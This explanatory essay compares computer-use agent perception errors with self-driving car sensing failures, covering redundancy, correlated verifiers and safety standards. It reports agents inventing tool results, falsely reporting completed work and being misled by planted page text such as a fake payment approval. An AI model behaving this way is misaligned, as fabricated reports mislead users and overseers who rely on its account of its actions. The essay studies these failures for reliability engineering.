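An agent can miss a dialog box, much as an automated vehicle can miss a pedestrian. Both also misidentify things, act on old information and lose track of what they observed earlier. The resemblance is weaker when an agent reports work it has not done, and there is almost none when an agent invents a tool's reply.

| Agent error | Driving error | How close is the match? |
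|---|---|---|
| Missed dialog | Missed object | Close, though a blocked click often does no harm |
| Invented element | Phantom object | Close if a faulty observation suggested the element, weak if the model made it up |
| Misread control | Misclassification | Close for a control's visible state, weaker for what the control does |
| Stale screenshot | Sensor delay | Similar mechanism, but a much longer delay |
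| Forgotten progress | Lost track | Partial, because an agent can often recover the record |
| False success | Cruise's misjudged collision | Partial, because a false report need not reflect a false belief |

### Testing the pairs

When a dialog hid the controls the agent needed, some of the tools that Shao and colleagues examined kept describing the page underneath. This is much like the Tesla crash in Florida, where the car's software never detected the trailer in its path. *A11y-Compressor* describes interface trees that do not separate a dialog's buttons from those behind it. This can cause a different error, in which the agent has evidence that the dialog exists but not that it is in front of the page. Cruise's software made a comparable mistake when it placed a pedestrian beside the car instead of in front of it.

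Phantom objects in driving usually start with a real signal. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz et al., 2017) gives the example of a lidar reflection from particles in the air. Interface trees have similar phantom entries. Zhang and colleagues, who tested agents on mismatched screenshots and trees, cite a human review of Android screens in which 10.6% of tree entries had no valid counterpart on the screen, and 37.4% of screens had at least one such entry in their trees.

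An agent can also invent an element that nothing in its input suggests. Shao and colleagues describe a phone agent, AppAgent, that caused an error by trying to tap element 70 when its software had detected only 66 elements. A harness can prevent this by checking the number against the list of detected elements, but a car has no complete list of the objects on the road to check against.

Misreading a greyed-out button as active is similar to misreading a red traffic light as green, because in both cases the system finds the right object but misjudges its state. Errors about what a control does have a weaker parallel in driving. Two identical icons can do different things in different programs, so an agent may identify an icon correctly and still not know what clicking it will do. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey of computer-use agents that one small icon or checkbox can have disproportionate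 consequences.

Stale screenshots and sensor delays both make a system act on where things used to be. In the desktop agent that Xu timed, the average gap between screenshot and action was 6.51 seconds. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover 130 metres in that time. The driving software that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe makes a new decision every 0.1 seconds, during which the car covers 2 metres. Agents can tolerate the longer delay because most screens stay still. But when a screen does change, the agent often has no way to compensate. It can't predict a pop-up from earlier movement, as a car can predict a cyclist's path.

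Forgotten progress resembles a lost track because in both cases the system no longer connects what it observes now with what came before. Uber's test car discarded a pedestrian's tracking history whenever it changed her label, and Codex's harness left the agent's edits out of a summary. The agent could still have found its edits by checking the files, whereas the car could only start a new history and had very little time to do so. Agents also lose information that no new observation would reveal, such as a spending limit the user mentioned an hour earlier.

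How closely a false success resembles the Cruise crash depends on why the agent was wrong. Cruise's software inferred a side impact from poor evidence and wrongly pulled the car over. An agent makes a similar error when it trusts a forged "Saved" message and goes on to write its final report. But an agent that claims to have read 200 files may have a complete record showing that it read 150. More evidence may not change what that agent reports, whereas better evidence about the pedestrian's position would have triggered an emergency stop in the Cruise car.

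### Why a fabricated result has no close sensor counterpart

When a lidar pulse does not return, the sensor records no distance, and the car's software may wrongly treat the space as empty. When an agent fails to look up a bank balance, it may instead invent a precise figure and give it to the customer. The closest equivalent in driving is probably a tracker that estimates the position of a cyclist who has gone behind a van. But the tracker uses a fixed rule to extrapolate from earlier measurements of a real cyclist, while an invented balance may not be based on any measurement.

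Agents can invent a value even when they have accurately received an empty reply. Kaynar and colleagues varied only the content of a tool's reply and found that agents fabricated an answer in 19.8% of runs where the reply was valid but empty. Agents were more honest in runs where they retried after a visible failure. In the 129 runs where an agent retried a visibly failed call at least three times, it fabricated an answer 7.0% of the time and reported the failure 82.2% of the time. The agents chose when to retry, so the retries may not have caused the honesty.

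The remedies also differ. A developer can improve a car's view of a dark road by adding a sensor, but an agent that has received "[REDACTED]" already has an accurate copy of the tool's reply. Sethi and colleagues greatly reduced dishonest answers without improving the tool's reply, by telling the model to report whether the lookup had failed.

### One look per step

A car's sensors keep sampling the road while its software makes decisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a slower vehicle 100 metres ahead that the software misses at one decision and detects at the next, 0.1 seconds later. The delay would not noticeably affect the ride. An agent, by contrast, typically acts on a single screenshot, so one misreading can lead directly to a wrong click.

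Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose that an agent misreads something, without noticing, in 0.1% of its steps. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task in *OSWorld 2.0*. If each call is one step, the chance of at least one undetected misreading in a task of that length is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>318</sup> ≈ 27%

The chance of at least one undetected misreading is only 3% for a 30-step task, about the average length in the original OSWorld. To keep that chance below 5% over 318 steps, the agent would have to make fewer than one undetected misreading in about 6,200 steps.

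The 0.1% rate is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If misreadings cluster in a few programs with confusing screens, the same number of errors will affect fewer tasks. A misreading can also be harmless, such as one about an advertisement the agent was going to ignore. But a misreading that does affect the task can be hard to recover from. When Zhang and colleagues gave agents one false value at the first step of live tasks, the agents recovered in at most 3% of cases.

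Agents can often wait before acting, which gives them an advantage over cars. If a page is not changing, an agent can inspect it five times before clicking "Save". The extra inspections help less if they can all fail for the same reason.

### Why redundancy works for sensors

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aimed for no more than one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. Confirming this rate directly would take more than a billion hours of test data, about what 3.3 million American drivers produce in a year. The researchers instead propose using three sensing subsystems based on different technologies and deciding by majority vote whether a situation is dangerous, so that the combined system makes a mistake only if at least two subsystems make it together.

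Let *p* be the highest probability that any one subsystem misses a danger or reports a false one. The probability that the combined system makes either mistake is at most:

6*cp*<sup>2</sup>

The 6 comes from three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of mistake. The factor *c* is how many times more often two subsystems fail together than they would if their failures were independent. If the failures are independent, *c* = 1, and the system meets the target even if each subsystem fails about 1.3 times in 100,000 hours. Developers could then test each subsystem on the order of 100,000 examples instead of a billion.

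This result depends on *c* staying small. If two subsystems always fail together, *c* equals 1/*p* and the bound becomes 6*p*, so the extra subsystems bring no benefit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect *c* to be small because the sensors have different physical weaknesses. Bad weather affects cameras more than radar, while irrelevant metal objects can cause radar errors but are unlikely to affect a camera. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make a camera miss objects and a lidar detect phantom ones.

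Testing the subsystems separately does not show that *c* is small. If joint failures were 1,000 times as common as independence implies, the combined system would miss its target by a factor of 1,000, yet a 100,000-hour test would probably not contain any. The case for redundancy therefore rests mainly on the physical reasons for expecting the sensors to fail differently.

### When several looks share one fault

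The same arithmetic applies to an agent that inspects its screen five times. If each look has a 10% chance of missing a dialog and the misses are independent, all five miss it with probability:

0.1<sup>5</sup> = 0.00001, or once in 100,000

Now suppose that 1% of the time the harness supplies the same frozen image for every look, taken before the dialog appeared. The probability that all five miss the dialog becomes:

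0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01, or about once in 100

The shared fault makes a complete miss about 1,000 times as likely. Even 100 looks would not bring the rate of complete misses below 1%, but one query that did not depend on the frozen image might.

An agent's channels can easily share a fault, because a screenshot and an interface tree describe the same application and reach the model through the same harness. If the application displays a value that it failed to save, both may show that value. A camera and a radar can also miss the same truck, but they measure it in different ways.

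A second channel also has to affect what the agent concludes about its environment. Zhang and colleagues compared four remedies for models that relied on a stale tree over a screenshot they had read correctly. Warnings in the prompt did not prevent wrong actions, and requiring extra proof before acting made the agent refuse more often. Only a check that made the agent look at the screen again when the tree and screenshot disagreed reduced its reliance on the false value and its task errors.

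Using several AI judges does not remove the problem. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates what happens when an answer must pass a series of checks. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, and each check accepts every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones. After five independent checks, 99.8% of the accepted answers would be correct. If the checks' errors have a correlation of 0.3, only 95.3% would be correct, so wrong answers would be about 20 times as common among those accepted. After ten checks, the failure rate would be about 3,000 times as high as it would be if the checks were independent.

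These figures come from a mathematical model with a chosen correlation, but Han also cites measurements that suggest the problem is real. In one study, 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, although they caught the same errors when someone else presented them. In another, nine judge models from seven families provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

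Different models can share a fault because they read the same evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) groups such models into one "epistemic fault domain", however differently their developers built them. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes an extreme case in software for a satellite catalogue. Two supposedly independent checks used the same table of constants, so they always interpreted status codes the same way. The errors emerged only when someone consulted the catalogue's own definitions.

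Checks are still worth having when their errors are partly correlated. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts earlier research on running several separately written versions of a program. The versions' failures were correlated, but one researcher found that combining the versions could still improve reliability.

For agents, the closest equivalent to adding a radar may be checking an action through a different route from the one used to perform it. In *OS-Helix* (2026), an agent created a spreadsheet chart with code, saw in the graphical interface that the result was wrong, and fixed it with more code. In another task, it edited slides through the interface and checked them with code. The paper presents these as successful examples, so they do not show how often the method works. The two routes are also not fully independent, because the same model interprets both results.

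### Open-ended interfaces and misleading text

The nuScenes driving benchmark has ten object classes, and a perception system can do much of its work with a list of that length. Roads also contain unexpected objects, such as the animals and the mattress fallen from a truck that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention, but a car can often avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is. An agent, however, usually has to know what a control does before it can use it, and any designer can create a control that no model has encountered.

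Agents also read text that can change what they try to do. Chen and colleagues call software "mixed-trust" because the user's wishes, ordinary page content, deceptive prompts and output from a compromised tool can all reach the model in the same stream. For example, a web page might contain a statement that the user has approved a payment, and the agent could read it correctly but be wrong to believe it. An attacker can also try to fool a car's camera, but a stop sign does not normally change the car's destination.

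After acting, the agent itself reports what happened. Crash investigators can work from a car's recorded data, but a user who asks an agent whether an order went through often gets only a sentence from the model that placed it. A log kept by the harness is closer to the car's data than the agent's report is.

### Software can report its exact state

Unlike a car, an agent can often look up the stored value it needs. For example, it can check with one database query whether it added a request to a hotel booking. This is the agent's greatest advantage over a car, and it makes some agent errors much easier to prevent than the driving errors they resemble.

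An agent has to recognise when it needs to query the system's state. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tests agents with a server error that is the same whether the server saved a change or discarded it. If the agent repeats the request without checking, it may place an order twice, and if it gives up, there may be no order at all. The agent can find out what happened by looking up the order, but not by reading the error more carefully.

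Sometimes the harness has the necessary information but does not pass it on. Shao and colleagues describe agents that treated a dead virtual machine as an ordinary screen and kept taking screenshots, refreshing and clicking. A harness can test whether the machine is still running and end the task if it is not.

Exact queries have limits besides the time they take. Some applications provide no way to read their stored data, so the agent has to rely on the screen. A query may also check something narrower than what the user cares about. For example, a mail server can confirm that it sent a message, but not that the recipient read it.

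### Measuring errors by their consequences

Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, argues that engineers should judge a sensing failure by its effect on the whole vehicle. Perception-error models are one way to do this. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write the perceived world as the true world *W* plus an error *E*. The driving software then chooses its response *R* from that imperfect picture:

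*R* = driving policy(*W* + *E*)

The researchers estimated *E* by running Apollo, an open-source perception system, on recorded drives from nuScenes. They divided the area around the car into zones and calculated how often the system detected objects in each zone, how long detections and gaps lasted, and how large the position errors were. A simulator could then add realistic errors to a list of true objects without producing artificial camera images or lidar signals.

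Apollo's driving software ran 500 times in each of three situations with each of three sensor setups. With only the camera model, the car came within a metre of a pedestrian crossing the road in 99.2% of runs. With lidar alone, or with all the sensors combined, it never did. Comparing detection rates alone would not have revealed this danger, because the camera setup detected the pedestrian about as often as the others. Its large position errors kept the driving software from anticipating the collision.

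When another vehicle was ahead, the car with the camera setup drove more slowly, so it came within a metre of an obstacle in only 59.0% of runs. The same perception system can therefore be more or less dangerous depending on how the car is driving. These results come from simulations of one driving program, and the researchers acknowledge that full validation would require physical tests.

How long an error lasts also matters. In an earlier version of the method, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, varied both the share of time an object went undetected and the average length of each gap. Agent errors also differ in duration. An agent that misreads a price once may correct itself at the next screenshot, but a wrong price in its notes can affect every later step.

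Researchers could test agents in this way by adding errors to accurate observations and measuring how often the task fails. BreakingWeb's forged replies and Gurram's altered tool arguments are similar tests, but in both, the researchers chose which faults to introduce, whereas a perception-error model reproduces faults at the rates found in recorded data. Agents are also harder to model because they often have no separate list of perceived objects. In such agents, the same model interprets the screenshot and chooses the click, so researchers cannot easily change what it perceives without also changing how it decides.

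### Hazards when nothing has broken

A vehicle can be dangerous even when every part works as designed. NHTSA found no defect in the Tesla that failed to brake for the crossing trailer, because its emergency braking did not cover that situation. ISO 26262, an international safety standard for cars, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448 complements it by covering hazards that arise without a malfunction, a field called "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

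*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that SOTIF covers two kinds of weakness, incomplete requirements and technical limitations. A requirement that doesn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk would be incomplete. An object detector that misclassifies a cyclist has a technical limitation. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) uses misclassification as its example of a hazard that the SOTIF standard addresses.

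The standard sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether developers know about them. Developers search for unknown hazards through analysis and testing, then try to make the known ones safe. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the explicit attention to unknown, unsafe situations as the standard's original contribution.

The distinction between a malfunction and an incomplete specification is useful for agents too, although ISO 21448 applies to road vehicles. An agent whose parser crashes over a missing comma has malfunctioned. If a tool returns "OK" after delivering a click, as its specification requires, and the agent then reports that it saved the record, nothing has malfunctioned. The specification was incomplete because it did not require evidence of the result, and a developer who looked only for bugs would miss the problem.

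Some authors have proposed applying driving concepts to AI systems more generally. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) recommends defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system should work properly. These might be certain streets in good weather for a robotaxi, or certain applications, screen sizes and permissions for an agent. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have adapted the car industry's levels of driving automation to AI agents. Those levels describe how much a system can do without supervision, so they are less useful for diagnosing a misread screen.

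*Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of methods for validating AI agents, found 61 papers on safety, of which 23 dealt with functional safety, 29 with deliberate attacks and 9 with both. It identifies a recurring gap in deciding when an agent with incomplete information should stop or hand over to a person. Stopping can be risky in software as well as on the road, since an agent that halts midway through moving files between two servers may leave some on neither.

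Transferring these methods is also open to objection. *ARGOS* (2026), a paper on robots that follow open-ended instructions, criticises hazard analysis that starts from a fixed list of functions such as "navigate" and "lift". A user can request something that is not on the list, and the risk depends on the details of the request. The criticism applies at least as well to software agents, which may receive a different kind of task every hour. Developers can still analyse the actions that many tasks share, such as deleting a file or sending a payment.

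*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that defining safety only for conditions inside a system's operational design domain is not enough, because the system must also avoid leaving that domain. Staying inside is especially hard for an agent that misperceives its surroundings, such as the Anthropic models that mistook the live internet for a simulation. Blocking internet access would stop such an agent, whereas a written boundary might not.

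*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian-braking system, notes that the SOTIF standard covers foreseeable misuse but excludes attacks. A developer who relied on SOTIF alone would therefore overlook a web page written to mislead an agent. *Beyond Component Testing* treats safety and security together, because one planted instruction can hijack a tool call and cause a physical hazard.

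### Why rates per mile and per task are not comparable

Suppose a car has one collision in 150,000 miles and an agent fails one task in three. These rates do not show which perceives better, because a mile and a task contain different numbers of chances to make an error.

A lecture from the University of Edinburgh (2026) converts miles into decisions by assuming an average speed of 20 mph and one decision every two seconds. A mile then takes three minutes and contains 90 decisions, so one collision in 150,000 miles is one in 13.5 million decisions. If the car makes a decision every 0.1 seconds instead, the same record becomes one collision in 270 million decisions, so its rate per decision looks 20 times better even though the car is no safer.

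Tasks vary just as much in length, so an agent could appear to get worse simply because its developers gave it longer tasks.

The two rates also count different events. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian on the pavement and drives past has no collision to report, whereas an agent can fail a benchmark task because of one wrong field. Recorded miles include long uneventful stretches, but benchmark designers often choose tasks that agents find difficult. The forum post *Humans are very reliable agents* notes that machine-learning benchmarks usually measure average performance, but people don't judge self-driving cars that way.

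Severity is the hardest difference to adjust for. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* contrasts a language model that produces nonsense with a car that can kill someone. The difference is smaller for agents that can delete a drive or send money, but most of their errors still waste time rather than kill anyone. A fairer comparison would count undetected errors per decision during ordinary use and record the harm each caused. Agent benchmarks and incident reports do not provide these data.
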